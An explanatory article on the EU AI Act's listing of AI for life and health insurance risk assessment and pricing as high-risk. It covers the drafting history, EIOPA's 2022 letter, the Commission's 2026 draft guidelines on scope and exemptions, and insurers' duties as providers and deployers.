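# Insurance under the EU AI Act and the role of EIOPA

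## How life and health insurance came to be listed as high-risk

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Under the Act, AI systems that insurers use to assess and price individuals for life and health cover are high-risk, and they are permitted only if the companies behind them meet a set of duties. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes them at point 5(c). The European Commission's original proposal did not contain this entry. It first appeared in a draft by the member states in late 2021, when it covered every kind of insurance. It was later removed, then restored for life and health insurance only.

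### How insurers price people, and how the Act sorts AI

An insurer collects premiums from many customers and pays out to the few who suffer a loss. Before accepting an applicant, it estimates how likely that person is to claim and how large the claim would be (risk assessment, the core of underwriting), then uses the estimate to set a premium (pricing). If people like the applicant have a 0.2% chance of dying within the year, a one-year life policy that pays €100,000 costs the insurer €200 on average. The premium is that sum plus expenses and a margin. An applicant with twice the risk costs €400 on average. Insurers turn down some applicants because their risk is too high.

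Actuaries, who are insurers' statisticians, make the estimates from past claims, sorted by factors such as age, smoking and medical history. For decades they have used generalised linear models (GLMs), statistical formulas that show each factor's effect separately. A machine-learning model instead picks up patterns and combinations of factors from the data, which can make the estimates more accurate but can also make it harder to explain why one applicant pays more than another.

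The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) is the EU agency that coordinates national insurance supervisors. It also advises the Commission, Parliament and Council on insurance, but it does not enforce the AI Act.

EIOPA (2022) told the EU's legislators in a letter that 31% of the insurers participating in a 2019 review of motor and health insurance were already using AI. In *Acting on AI*, an essay for the insurers' federation Insurance Europe, EIOPA's chairperson, Petra Hielkema, described uses across the business, from working out what policyholders want to handling claims and detecting fraud. She also noted that insurers may use data on age or disability to set prices, which companies in some other sectors may not do. This makes insurance an awkward case for any law about discrimination, because insurance works by sorting people by risk.

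The Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. The European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025) describes four levels: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and all other systems, which the Act leaves unregulated. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its intended use is listed in Annex III. Insurance is on that list. A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027.

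Those duties fall on companies that act as providers or deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer, called a "user" in the early drafts, uses the system in its work. An insurer that builds its own pricing model is both a provider and a deployer.

### The first insurance entry, 2021

A law of this kind needs the agreement of the Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states sit, and of the European Parliament. In the Council a different government takes the chair, or presidency, every six months and writes the compromise drafts. The insurance entry changed at nearly every stage:

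| Date | Text | Insurance uses on the high-risk list | Small firms exempt? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | None | Not applicable |
| November 2021 | Slovenian presidency draft | Premium setting, underwriting and claims assessment, in all lines of insurance | No |
| December 2022 | Council general approach | Risk assessment and pricing of natural persons in life and health insurance | Yes |
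| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Decisions on whether natural persons are eligible for health and life insurance | No |
| 2024 | Final Act | Risk assessment and pricing of natural persons in life and health insurance | No |

Point 5 of the Commission's list covered access to essential services, with three items: decisions on public benefits, credit scoring, and the dispatch of emergency services. It did not mention insurance. The wording is reproduced in the left-hand column of the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a table of comments from 17 governments dated 18 November 2021.

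Two governments asked in their comments for insurance to be added to the high-risk list. Austria wanted to add individual risk assessments of people seeking essential services, "including insurance contracts", along with personalised pricing and the rating of customers by their history of complaints. It argued from consumer interests that these uses carry a risk to fundamental rights comparable to that of credit scoring. Of all the comments, this came closest to the case a consumer group would make. Poland proposed adding assessments of people's "underwriting capacity" to the credit-scoring item, but suggested in the same comment that the Council might delete that item.

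Austria's comparison has some merit, because mortgage lenders often ask for life cover, so being refused either a loan or a life policy can keep a family from buying a house. But the Czech government had already objected to the credit-scoring item, arguing that EU consumer-credit law covered the matter and a second layer of rules was redundant. Insurers and EIOPA soon made much the same argument about insurance.

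On 29 November 2021 the Slovenian presidency circulated the first compromise draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). A new point 5(d) listed AI systems for "insurance premium setting, underwritings and claims assessments", which went further than Austria or Poland had asked. Austria had limited its version to natural persons and kept an exemption for small providers that build systems for their own use. The Slovenian wording had neither limit. It covered motor, home and liability insurance as well as policies sold to companies, and it added claims assessment, which neither government had mentioned.

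It is unclear where the claims item came from. The presidency said in its cover note that it had added insurance, but not at whose request, and the Council released the table of governments' comments with passages blanked out. The presidency did explain the entry as a whole. In recital 37 (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles), it wrote that if badly designed or used, AI in these tasks can have serious consequences for people's lives, "including financial exclusion and discrimination".

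### What insurers and EIOPA asked for

The German insurers' association, the GDV, published an opinion against the new entry on 26 January 2022. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an article by the software vendor msg insurance suite, the association called the addition unjustified. It pointed to the strict rules insurers already follow and to the principle that premiums reflect risk, whether or not AI calculates them.

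EIOPA itself intervened on 4 July 2022, when Hielkema wrote to the internal market commissioner Thierry Breton, to Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, and to the Czech finance minister Zbyněk Stanjura, whose government had taken over the Council presidency three days earlier. EIOPA asked them to keep all insurance uses off the high-risk list "at this stage" and to decide whether any belonged there only after a comprehensive impact assessment. In the meantime, it said, the AI Act should leave the detail to insurance law.

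The argument rested on two directives. Solvency II already requires insurers to have effective risk management and governance, and the Insurance Distribution Directive (IDD) governs how they design and sell products. A high-risk listing would duplicate some of these rules, and EIOPA gave the AI Act's requirement of a quality management system as an example. EIOPA acknowledged a weakness in the argument, which was that insurers did not widely use AI when the EU adopted the directives, so legislators had not taken its specific features into account. To fill the gap, EIOPA had a set of non-binding governance principles that an expert group drew up in 2021, and it offered to issue guidelines of its own.

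An annex to the letter held more modest requests, useful even if the main one failed:

- The Act's definition of AI should be narrower, because the proposed one also captured GLMs, which insurers had long used under existing supervision.
- Any special requirements should cover only those lines of insurance that matter for fundamental rights, with the focus on systems that affect large numbers of natural persons. Corporate clients mattered less.
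- If claims management came into the Act, the legislators should define it tightly, since insurers use AI for many different tasks there, fraud detection among them.
- Small insurers and start-ups should get the same treatment as small firms in banking.

EIOPA also asked the legislators to make the three European Supervisory Authorities (EIOPA and its counterparts for banking and securities markets) permanent observers at meetings of the European AI Board, the new body through which national authorities would coordinate their application of the Act. It wanted the three authorities to have a stronger role in setting the criteria for high-risk uses in finance. EIOPA reasoned that if insurance were listed as high-risk, someone at the meetings would have to adapt the general requirements to insurance practice.

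### The Council drops the entry, then restores part of it

The insurance entry disappeared from the Council's drafts either before the letter or in the months after it. The evidence is the word "reinsert" in the Czech presidency's draft of 19 October, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2022). The presidency explained there that it was adding an item to "reinsert some specific use cases from the area of insurance", but not why the entry had been removed or why it was being restored.

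The timing suggests that EIOPA's letter may have contributed to the deletion, but the link is uncertain. The letter went out one day before the Czech presidency held a debate on several open questions, including how to classify systems as high-risk. The presidency put the options with the widest support into a new draft that same month, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2022) in its version of 23 September. But neither of those two cover notes mentions the letter, and the French presidency, which wrote the draft of June 2022, may already have removed the entry.

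The trade outlet PYMNTS reported in November 2022 that governments had argued heatedly over which insurance applications to list as high-risk, and that a late change kept only health and life insurance on the list and left the rest to sectoral law. The member states' ambassadors unanimously backed the resulting text on 18 November, and ministers adopted it on 6 December as the Council's "general approach", its position for negotiations with Parliament.

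Point 5(d) of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2022), in its version of 25 November, covers "risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons" in life and health insurance. Unlike the Slovenian draft, it does not cover claims assessment, motor or home insurance, or policies for corporate clients. A new provision exempts micro and small enterprises that put a system into service for their own use. The EU's standard definition limits these to firms with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or balance-sheet total, so the exemption would have helped small insurers and start-ups but hardly any large national insurer.

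The Council explained in recital 37 that it added the exemption because credit scoring already had one and the financial sector should have a consistent approach. The exemption applied only if the small firm itself provided the system and used it to sell its own insurance products. The Council gave no reason for choosing life and health over other lines of insurance beyond the general warning about exclusion and discrimination. That warning now referred to people's "life and health", where the Slovenian version had only "life".

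The outcome looks like a defeat for EIOPA on the main request in its letter and close to a success on the smaller ones. The entry now concerned natural persons, in the lines of insurance where fundamental rights are most plausibly at stake. It left out claims and treated small insurers the same as small lenders. Governments could have arrived at all of this without EIOPA, and the Council did not credit it when explaining the changes.

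EIOPA gained less on the definition of AI. The Council limited it to machine learning and to logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which seemed to match what EIOPA wanted, but the presidency's September draft had named logistic regression, a type of GLM, as an example of machine learning. After the general approach, Hielkema acknowledged progress but still found the definition too broad. She restated that no insurance use should count as high-risk for now. She also asked for an express statement in the Act that models for calculating an insurer's capital requirements are not high-risk, since they use non-personal data and already need a supervisor's approval. She repeated EIOPA's wish for a greater role in the AI Board, especially if life and health pricing stayed on the list.

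Insurers complained about the procedure. In Insurance Europe's *Insurers criticise inclusion of sector in AI Act high-risk list* (2022), William Vidonja, the federation's head of conduct and business, said on the day of the vote that the Council had singled out insurance without "any proper analysis or impact assessment". He acknowledged one other addition, safety components in digital infrastructure. The Council likewise reported adding two uses to the Commission's list, critical digital infrastructure and life and health insurance, and deleting three.

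### Parliament's version and the final text

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. Its summary of that position, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes the entry as covering systems that make or strongly influence the decision on whether a person qualifies for health or life insurance. Read literally, this would have left out a model that only sets the premium for an applicant the insurer has already accepted, although a high enough premium keeps people out as surely as a refusal does. The Council's text names the same lines of insurance but covers both eligibility and pricing.

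Council, Parliament and Commission then negotiated a common text in trilogues. Insurance Europe had failed to keep insurance off the list, and in its *Key messages in view of the ongoing trilogue discussions* the federation turned to the terms of the listing. It opposed the exemption for small firms, arguing that the level of risk depends on how a system is used, not on the size of its provider. It welcomed Parliament's idea of letting providers avoid the high-risk classification if they can demonstrate that their system poses no significant risk, even though its use is on the list.

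The final Act, which the EU published on 12 July 2024, uses the Council's wording but drops its exemption for small insurers. A second European Parliament summary, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes the entry as risk assessment and pricing of life and health insurance for individuals. The entry moved from point 5(d) to 5(c). Insurance Europe had asked for the exemption to be removed, but trilogues take place behind closed doors, and the Act's recitals do not explain why it was dropped or why the negotiators chose pricing over eligibility. How to interpret exactly which systems the wording covers was still an open question in 2026.

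The official justification is in recital 58, which grew out of the Council's recital 37. The legislators reasoned that these systems can significantly affect a person's livelihood. If companies do not design, develop and use them properly, the systems can also infringe fundamental rights and have serious consequences for life and health, including the recital's named examples of financial exclusion and discrimination. The reference to livelihood is new for insurance; in the Council's version it had applied to people who depend on public benefits. It treats private life and health cover as something a person can hardly do without. Under the same recital, systems that EU law provides for to calculate insurers' capital requirements are not high-risk, as Hielkema had requested.

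In recital 58, the legislators object to badly built or badly used systems rather than to risk-based pricing itself, so an insurer can still charge a smoker more than a non-smoker. They cited no cases or figures on how often AI pricing had harmed anyone, so the listing is based on potential harm. The impact assessment that EIOPA and the insurers had wanted beforehand would have been the natural place to look for such evidence.

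## Which insurance systems count as high-risk

Point 5(c) covers AI systems intended to be used for "risk assessment and pricing in relation to ..." for life or health insurance. The Act does not define risk assessment, pricing, or life and health insurance. The fullest official reading of these terms is in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment on 19 May 2026.

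The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably start from the guidelines. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a vendor's guide, a company that departs from them will need to document its reasons. The same guide reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. In September, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a help page for companies, still described the text as a draft, and there was no sign of a final version by early December.

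### What the words cover

Software can be high-risk under the Act only if it is an AI system, which the Act defines as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A program that looks up a premium in a fixed table would not normally qualify, and it is disputed whether a generalised linear model (GLM) does.

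A system's intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, as shown in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider must decide this before launch, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services* interprets the draft to mean that one high-risk function makes a broad system high-risk as a whole, even if risk assessment is not its main purpose. The European Commission warns that a vendor cannot avoid high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its sales material. An insurer that sets a general-purpose language model to assess life insurance applications changes its intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk and gives the insurer the provider's duties.

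The European Commission thinks "risk assessment and pricing" covers systems that do either, though read strictly the phrase could mean only systems that do both. It reasons that a model that only assesses risk can lead an insurer to refuse someone, which is the kind of exclusion recital 58 warns about. Under the strict reading, an insurer could also easily avoid the rules by putting the assessment in one program and the pricing in another. The Commission gives less support for including systems that only set prices, noting only that pricing usually presupposes a risk assessment.

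It defines both risk assessment and pricing broadly. Risk assessment means evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to offer, refuse, revoke or deliver cover, or on what terms, including exclusions and deductibles. Pricing means the methods and criteria for determining premiums. Both definitions also apply after the sale, so a model that reassesses existing customers and changes their terms is in scope.

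Natural persons include sole traders and freelancers. A system that assesses both people and companies is in scope, unlike one that assesses only companies. The Commission's examples on this point come from lending and do not settle the case of an employer that buys one life policy for all its staff. Although the customer is a company, a model that uses each employee's age and health appears to be evaluating natural persons.

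### Which policies are life or health insurance

Member states define life and health insurance differently, so the Commission drew on the lists of insurance classes in Solvency II. It treated the life classes as life insurance and two of the non-life classes, accident and sickness, as health insurance.

| Product | In scope? | The Commission's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Life insurance | Yes | Point 5(c) names it |
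| Accident and sickness | Yes | Usually pays for medical treatment |
| Private long-term care | Yes | A health insurance service with a similar effect on livelihoods |
| Credit life, which repays a loan if the borrower dies | Yes | Still life insurance, whatever its role in the loan |
| Personal pensions | Some | Can significantly affect a person's livelihood in old age |
| Insurance-based investment products | No | None given |
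| Motor, home and other lines | No | Not life or health insurance |

An insurance system can be high-risk whether the insurer is a private company or a public-law body, and even if a private health policy only supplements a universal public system. Many accident policies pay a fixed sum rather than the medical bills, which slightly weakens the reason for including accident cover. The Commission does not say whether this difference matters.

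Solvency II's life classes include life insurance linked to investment funds. But many of those policies are also insurance-based investment products, the EU's term for policies whose maturity or surrender value depends on the markets, and the Commission excludes these products. The specific exclusion presumably overrides the general reference to the life classes. If so, an insurer that sells only fund-linked policies could assess applicants with a mortality model without falling under the high-risk rules, while a competitor using an identical model for plain life cover would have to follow them. The rules would still apply to an insurer that used one model for both products, since one covered use is enough.

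The Actuarial Association of Europe, whose members represent more than 29,000 actuaries, objected to this kind of result in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026). It warned that identical models applied to identical risks could be high-risk in one legal form and out of scope in another, which gives insurers a reason to choose the second form. It asked the Commission to classify by the substance of the risk instead of the product label. That would be fairer but harder to apply, because insurers and authorities could argue at length over whether two risks are the same, whereas a label is easy to check. It could also bring more systems under the entry. The association asked whether AI that manages the investments inside these products belongs in scope, since bad investment decisions can harm policyholders.

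PensionsEurope (2026), which represents national associations of pension funds, wants the reference to personal pensions deleted. It argued that point 5(c) does not mention pensions and that guidance "should not expand the normative content" of the law. It also said that a test based on "significant impact" on livelihood in old age does not set a clear legal boundary. PensionsEurope said the Commission should use the procedure for amending the list if it believes AI in pensions carries comparable risks.

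PensionsEurope has a good case on procedure. The Commission describes Annex III as exhaustive and open to change only through a delegated act, a formal amendment for which the AI Act sets conditions. But some personal pensions are already life insurance. An insurer that promises a customer an income for life is selling an annuity, which Solvency II classes as life insurance, so the Commission could cover those pensions without mentioning pensions. The objection is stronger for products that no insurer underwrites. The Actuarial Association of Europe was less critical. It did not object to treating comparable risks alike, but noted that the Act never defines "pension" and asked where the boundary lies.

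### Group prices, product design, claims and fraud

One of the European Commission's examples of high-risk pricing is an AI system that predicts the expected annual medical cost of a risk group, without assessing any individual. The system may add expenses and a profit margin, and the result becomes the premium for every member of the group.

An AI system used to design life insurance products, however, is out of scope. It analyses demographic and behavioural data, finds groups of people whom existing policies serve badly, and recommends features or pricing models for them. The Commission's reason is that the system does not evaluate a particular person's risk profile, which is also true of the medical-cost model.

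The two examples are consistent if the test is whether the system's output becomes a price that someone pays. Under that test, a design tool that drafts a table of rates is out of scope as long as actuaries treat the table as one idea among several. If the insurer adopts the table unchanged, the tool has in effect set the premiums. The Commission excludes design tools only if they are not meant for "risk assessment and pricing in individual cases", which does not settle whether a tool used this way is excluded. The Actuarial Association of Europe raised a related case, in which AI sorts past claims into clusters, the clusters inform the risk groups, and a transparent method under human supervision then produces the premiums. It asked for confirmation that the AI step does not make the whole process high-risk.

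Claims handling is outside point 5(c), because checking whether a claim is valid or deciding how much to pay is neither risk assessment nor pricing. The drafting history supports this, because the 2021 version named claims assessment and the Council's later wording left it out. The actuaries asked why concern for people's livelihoods should stop once the customer has a contract, when a refused health claim can hurt as much as an exclusion in the policy. They were objecting to the law itself, and their association also suggested adding claims systems to Annex III where automated decisions materially affect the benefits an insurer has promised.

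The insurance entry, point 5(c), has no express exception for fraud detection, unlike the credit-scoring entry, point 5(b). An underwriting model that also flags suspicious applications is therefore high-risk as a whole, unless the fraud feature is a distinct system. A stand-alone fraud detector is not high-risk.

The boundary is also hard to draw for insurers' capital models. Under recital 58 these models are not high-risk, but a model that also prices individual applicants is. Under Solvency II, insurers are expected to use their internal models widely in running the business, which makes the two uses awkward to separate. If a separate pricing system merely uses the capital model's results as an input, the European Commission treats only the pricing system as high-risk. The Commission's detailed examples are about banks, and the actuaries asked for some about insurers.

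### The exemption for minor tasks

A system can fall under point 5(c) and still avoid the high-risk duties. Article 6(3) lets the provider exempt it if its task is one of these:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished, such as tidying the language of a text
- comparing completed human decisions with earlier ones to find inconsistencies, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the matter
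- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files

The Commission wants these conditions read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Under the last one, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), pointing a person to relevant data could count as preparatory, but a specific recommendation or evaluation could not. The provider itself assesses whether the conditions are met. It must document its reasons before launch and register the system in an EU database, and it risks a penalty if an authority finds it misclassified the system to get around the rules.

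The exemption does not cover any system that profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law: automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as health, behaviour or economic situation. Simply sorting people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling, but using those categories to predict something about them is. The exemption is for minor tasks that do not affect the substance of a decision, whereas a profile is a judgement about the person on which the decision builds.

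This rules out most of the exemption for life and health underwriting. A model that estimates an applicant's chance of dying from age, smoking and medical history evaluates that person's health, which almost certainly counts as profiling. The Actuarial Association of Europe conceded that individual pricing models "plausibly" profile people and asked for practical guidance. A model that prices a whole risk group from aggregate figures might avoid profiling, but it would still fall outside the exemption because setting a premium is not a minor task.

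Putting an underwriter between the model and the customer does not by itself take the model out of the high-risk category. In the European Commission's view, classification depends on purpose, and a mortality model has the same purpose whether its score goes directly to the applicant or to an underwriter first. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if providing that oversight changed a system's classification. A human role can serve as evidence that a tool's task is procedural or preparatory, but it has little other bearing on classification.

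The actuaries also asked the Commission to concentrate on systems that decide autonomously and be less strict with tools that inform a human decision. They wanted sign-off by the actuarial function, a control role that Solvency II requires insurers to have, to count as meaningful human oversight for both the oversight duty and the exemption. This request is compatible with the draft for the oversight duty but not for the exemption, because a score for a particular applicant remains an evaluation of that applicant, whoever has signed off on the model.

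### A life insurer with five tools

Suppose an insurer sells one-year life policies online. A chatbot answers questions and records the applicant's details, including health. A document reader turns doctors' letters into database fields. A machine-learning model uses this information to estimate the applicant's chance of dying within the year. A calculator converts that estimate into a premium. If the customer dies, a claims checker compares the death certificate with the policy terms.

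| Tool | Classification on its own | What would change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot | Outside point 5(c) | Judging applicants or working out quotes itself |
| Document reader | Exempt as a narrow procedural task, if point 5(c) covers it at all | Rating a diagnosis as serious, or ranking documents by usefulness |
| Mortality score | High-risk, with no exemption because it profiles | Only a different purpose |
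| Premium calculator | High-risk if it is an AI system | Being a fixed formula that infers nothing |
| Claims checker | Outside point 5(c) | Reassessing the customer's risk in order to revoke or change a policy |

In June 2026 the British insurer Aviva began offering initial life insurance quotes inside ChatGPT, with customers completing the application on Aviva's own website (Lehtmets, 2026, *The Commission just drew the high-risk AI line for insurers*). An EU insurer that did the same would have to establish where the price comes from, because a chat window that displays a figure from the insurer's pricing system is not itself doing the pricing.

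The tools must also be classified together. The European Commission treats AI systems that work together as a single system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. This prevents companies from avoiding the rules by splitting a high-risk system into parts that look harmless. In this example, the mortality score draws on the chatbot's notes and the document reader's fields, and the premium depends on the score. All four tools would therefore count as one high-risk system, although a premium calculator that is only a fixed formula would be ordinary software attached to it. The document reader would lose its exemption. A chatbot that only explained the product could remain outside the high-risk system. The claims checker could too, provided the insurer runs it separately and does not use its findings in underwriting.

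It is unclear whether the document reader is exempt. Recital 53 of the Act gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. But an insurer reads doctors' letters to assess applicants, so the output nearly always feeds the assessment, and on a strict interpretation of the combination rule, hardly any document reader used in underwriting could be exempt. Faithful transcription arguably doesn't influence the assessment, because an underwriter would have reached the same result from the letter. That argument fails if the system makes a material error, such as dropping the "no" from "no history of heart disease".

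The Actuarial Association of Europe asked the Commission to classify each AI system separately instead of treating every step of a workflow as high-risk because one of them is. Business groups in other sectors raised a similar concern when the consultation closed in July, warning that the draft could put too many systems in the high-risk category (Borak, 2026, *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*).

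## What insurers must do and who checks them

An online life insurer that builds a mortality score and uses it on applicants has the duties of both a provider and a deployer. If it buys the score from a vendor, it normally has only the deployer's duties, unless it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it or changes its purpose. The main duties start on 2 December 2027, but an insurer whose model is already in service by then may avoid them as long as it does not change the design.

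### The new date and models already in use

The AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start. It postponed those duties by sixteen months for systems listed in Annex III. The legislators did this because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

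For established insurers, Article 111(2) may matter more than the date the high-risk rules start to apply. It exempts systems already in service before 2 December 2027 from those rules unless their design changes significantly from that date on. A mortality model launched in November 2027 could run for years without registration or a rights assessment, while a competitor's identical model launched in January 2028 would need both. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which might apply to some public-law insurers, but private insurers have no final deadline.

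The meaning of "significant change" is unclear. Recital 177 of the Act equates it with a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose, but older models never had such an assessment. Insurers regularly refit their models as new claims come in. Updating the weights of the same variables looks like maintenance, and replacing a GLM with a neural network looks like a new design, but a refit that adds two variables and drops one could be either. The European Parliament and Council explained the rule in terms of "individual units" of the same type and model, which suits machines better than a model with a single copy on an insurer's server.

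The rule also gives insurers a reason to launch a model before the deadline and then avoid improving it. This is a poor incentive because an old model gradually becomes less accurate as mortality and medicine change.

### Duties as provider

The insurer starts with risk management under Article 9 of the Act. It identifies the risks that the score poses to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, takes measures against them, tests the system against thresholds set beforehand, and repeats this throughout the system's life. Insurers already manage mostly financial risks, but Article 9 requires them to consider harm to the applicant, such as a score that overstates the risk of insuring someone with a rare disability because few past customers had it.

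According to the law firm CMS, Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Representativeness is a particular problem for insurers because they hold claims data only on people they accepted. A company that turned away most applicants with diabetes for twenty years has little data on how long people with diabetes live.

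The provider must also look for bias in the data and correct it. Testing for ethnic bias usually requires data on ethnicity, which the GDPR restricts. Article 4a, added by the AI Omnibus, lets providers use such data exceptionally if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, may not pass it on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article does not permit the use of ethnicity in setting prices.

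Before launch, the insurer must write technical documentation on the model's design, data and tests, and keep it for ten years. The system must log events automatically so that someone can later trace what went wrong. The insurer must also design the system so that a person can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. An underwriter with thirty seconds per case and no authority to depart from the score would be unlikely to meet this requirement.

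Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider states in the instructions for use. The accuracy of a mortality score is difficult to check quickly. If the model estimates a 0.2% chance of dying within the year for each of 10,000 customers, about 20 should die, and a serious error would soon show in the total. Among 500 customers with the same estimate, the expected number is one death, so an insurer could need many years of its own claims, or outside data, to find out whether the score is fair to a small group.

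The insurer checks its own documentation and quality management, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, without needing an outside body to approve the system. The European Parliament and Council noted in the AI Omnibus that biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that involve outside assessors. The insurer then registers the score in a public EU database. It monitors the score's performance in use and reports serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights count as serious incidents, so an insurer that discovers its score discriminates unlawfully may have to report itself. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties start.

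### Duties as deployer

As a deployer, the insurer must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people with real authority, and keep the logs for at least six months. Under Article 26, as published on the European Commission's help site, it must also suspend use of the system and alert the authority if it has reason to think that normal use poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them, even if the system only assists an underwriter, but the article does not specify when or how.

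Most private companies that use high-risk AI do not have to assess its effect on fundamental rights. Insurers and lenders do, and recital 96 names them expressly. Under Article 27, the insurer must describe the following before first use:

- the process in which it will use the score
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the score is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
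- how human oversight will work
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The insurer sends the results of its fundamental rights impact assessment to the market surveillance authority and updates the assessment when the facts change. Insurers that process health data on a large scale usually also need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. The AI Omnibus lets them refer to that document in the fundamental rights impact assessment or copy relevant parts into it.

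The Act does not explain how to measure a risk to a right. The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero sets out one method in a note prepared for the Commission's research directorate. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) described the note in November. The assessor rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, based on the probability and severity of harm, the number of people affected and how hard the harm is to remedy. The method does not use numerical scores or average across rights, so strong data security cannot compensate for a high risk of discrimination. An annex lists life and health insurance pricing among the uses that can affect consumer protection.

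The method would suit a mortality score, but an insurer that adopts it gets no legal protection. Mantelero wrote the note for researchers applying for EU funding, and it carries a disclaimer that it is not official guidance. Its web sources date from early 2024, and it does not mention the AI Omnibus. Mantelero also warns that in data protection assessments, "attention paid to fundamental rights other than data protection is limited", as quoted by Rijo. If that is right, an insurer that copies large parts of its existing data protection assessment will also give those other rights limited attention.

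An applicant whom the insurer refuses or charges more can ask for an explanation under Article 86 if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the applicant considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The insurer must then explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A useful answer might be that the system's score doubled the applicant's estimated risk because of a heart condition, and that the underwriter followed the score.

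The Article 86 right to an explanation applies only where EU law does not already provide one. According to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, it therefore matters only where a person has no such right under the GDPR. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, such as an instant online refusal. Article 86 is more useful when an underwriter makes the final decision using a score. Even then the GDPR may apply, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

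*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, cites a case in which an algorithm judged a woman too unreliable for a phone contract. The Court required an intelligible account of the procedure actually used, and BEUC argues that the same standard applies under the AI Act. This is plausible, since both laws refer to "meaningful" information or explanations. BEUC also wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked, so that people know whether they have grounds for a complaint. That goes beyond Article 86, which only gives people a right to obtain an explanation.

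It is unclear when this right begins. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, and the AI Omnibus did not move that date. But the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply to insurance until December 2027, and Article 111(2) exempts older systems. Someone refused life cover in 2026 would have a much better chance of getting an explanation under the GDPR.

### What existing governance already covers

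In its 2022 letter, EIOPA cited the requirement for a quality management system as an example of duplication. The legislators addressed most of that objection in Article 17. An insurer that complies with the governance rules in financial services law is treated as having met the requirement, except for the parts on risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting. Other articles contain smaller concessions.

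| Duty | What the insurer can reuse | What remains to be done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Existing governance counts as compliance | The three excepted parts |
| Risk management (Article 9) | It can extend existing procedures | Assess risks to applicants |
| Documentation and logs (Articles 18, 19 and 26) | It keeps them with its financial services records | Produce them |
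| Monitoring after launch, as provider (Article 72) | It can use existing systems if they protect people equally well | Write a monitoring plan |
| Monitoring of use, as deployer (Article 26) | Existing governance counts as compliance | Report risks and incidents |
| Data quality, human oversight and accuracy (Articles 10, 14 and 15) | No special concession | Meet the requirements in full |
| Conformity assessment and registration (Articles 43 and 49) | No special concession | Carry out both |
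| Rights assessment (Article 27) | Parts of the data protection assessment | Cover the other rights |

The relief for insurers is mostly procedural. An insurer does not have to build a second control system or archive, but it still has to show that its training data are representative and its score is accurate. The concession on quality management is generous because, as EIOPA had acknowledged, the financial rules were not written with AI in mind. The legislators partly corrected for this by requiring insurers to take account of any harmonised AI standards.

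Germany's private health insurers still consider the package excessive. Their association, the PKV-Verband, argued that Solvency II, financial supervision, equality law and data protection law already cover the risks. It added that insurers' obligation to accept applicants prevents systematic exclusion. That is a serious argument about German health insurance, but the obligation does not protect people whom life insurers reject.

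### Which authority is responsible

The AI Act leaves enforcement mainly to national market surveillance authorities. For insurers, Article 74 gives this role to their existing financial supervisor if the AI system is directly connected with the financial service, as a mortality score clearly is. A member state may choose another authority if it ensures coordination. Recital 158 extends this approach to companies under Solvency II and the IDD, including insurance intermediaries.

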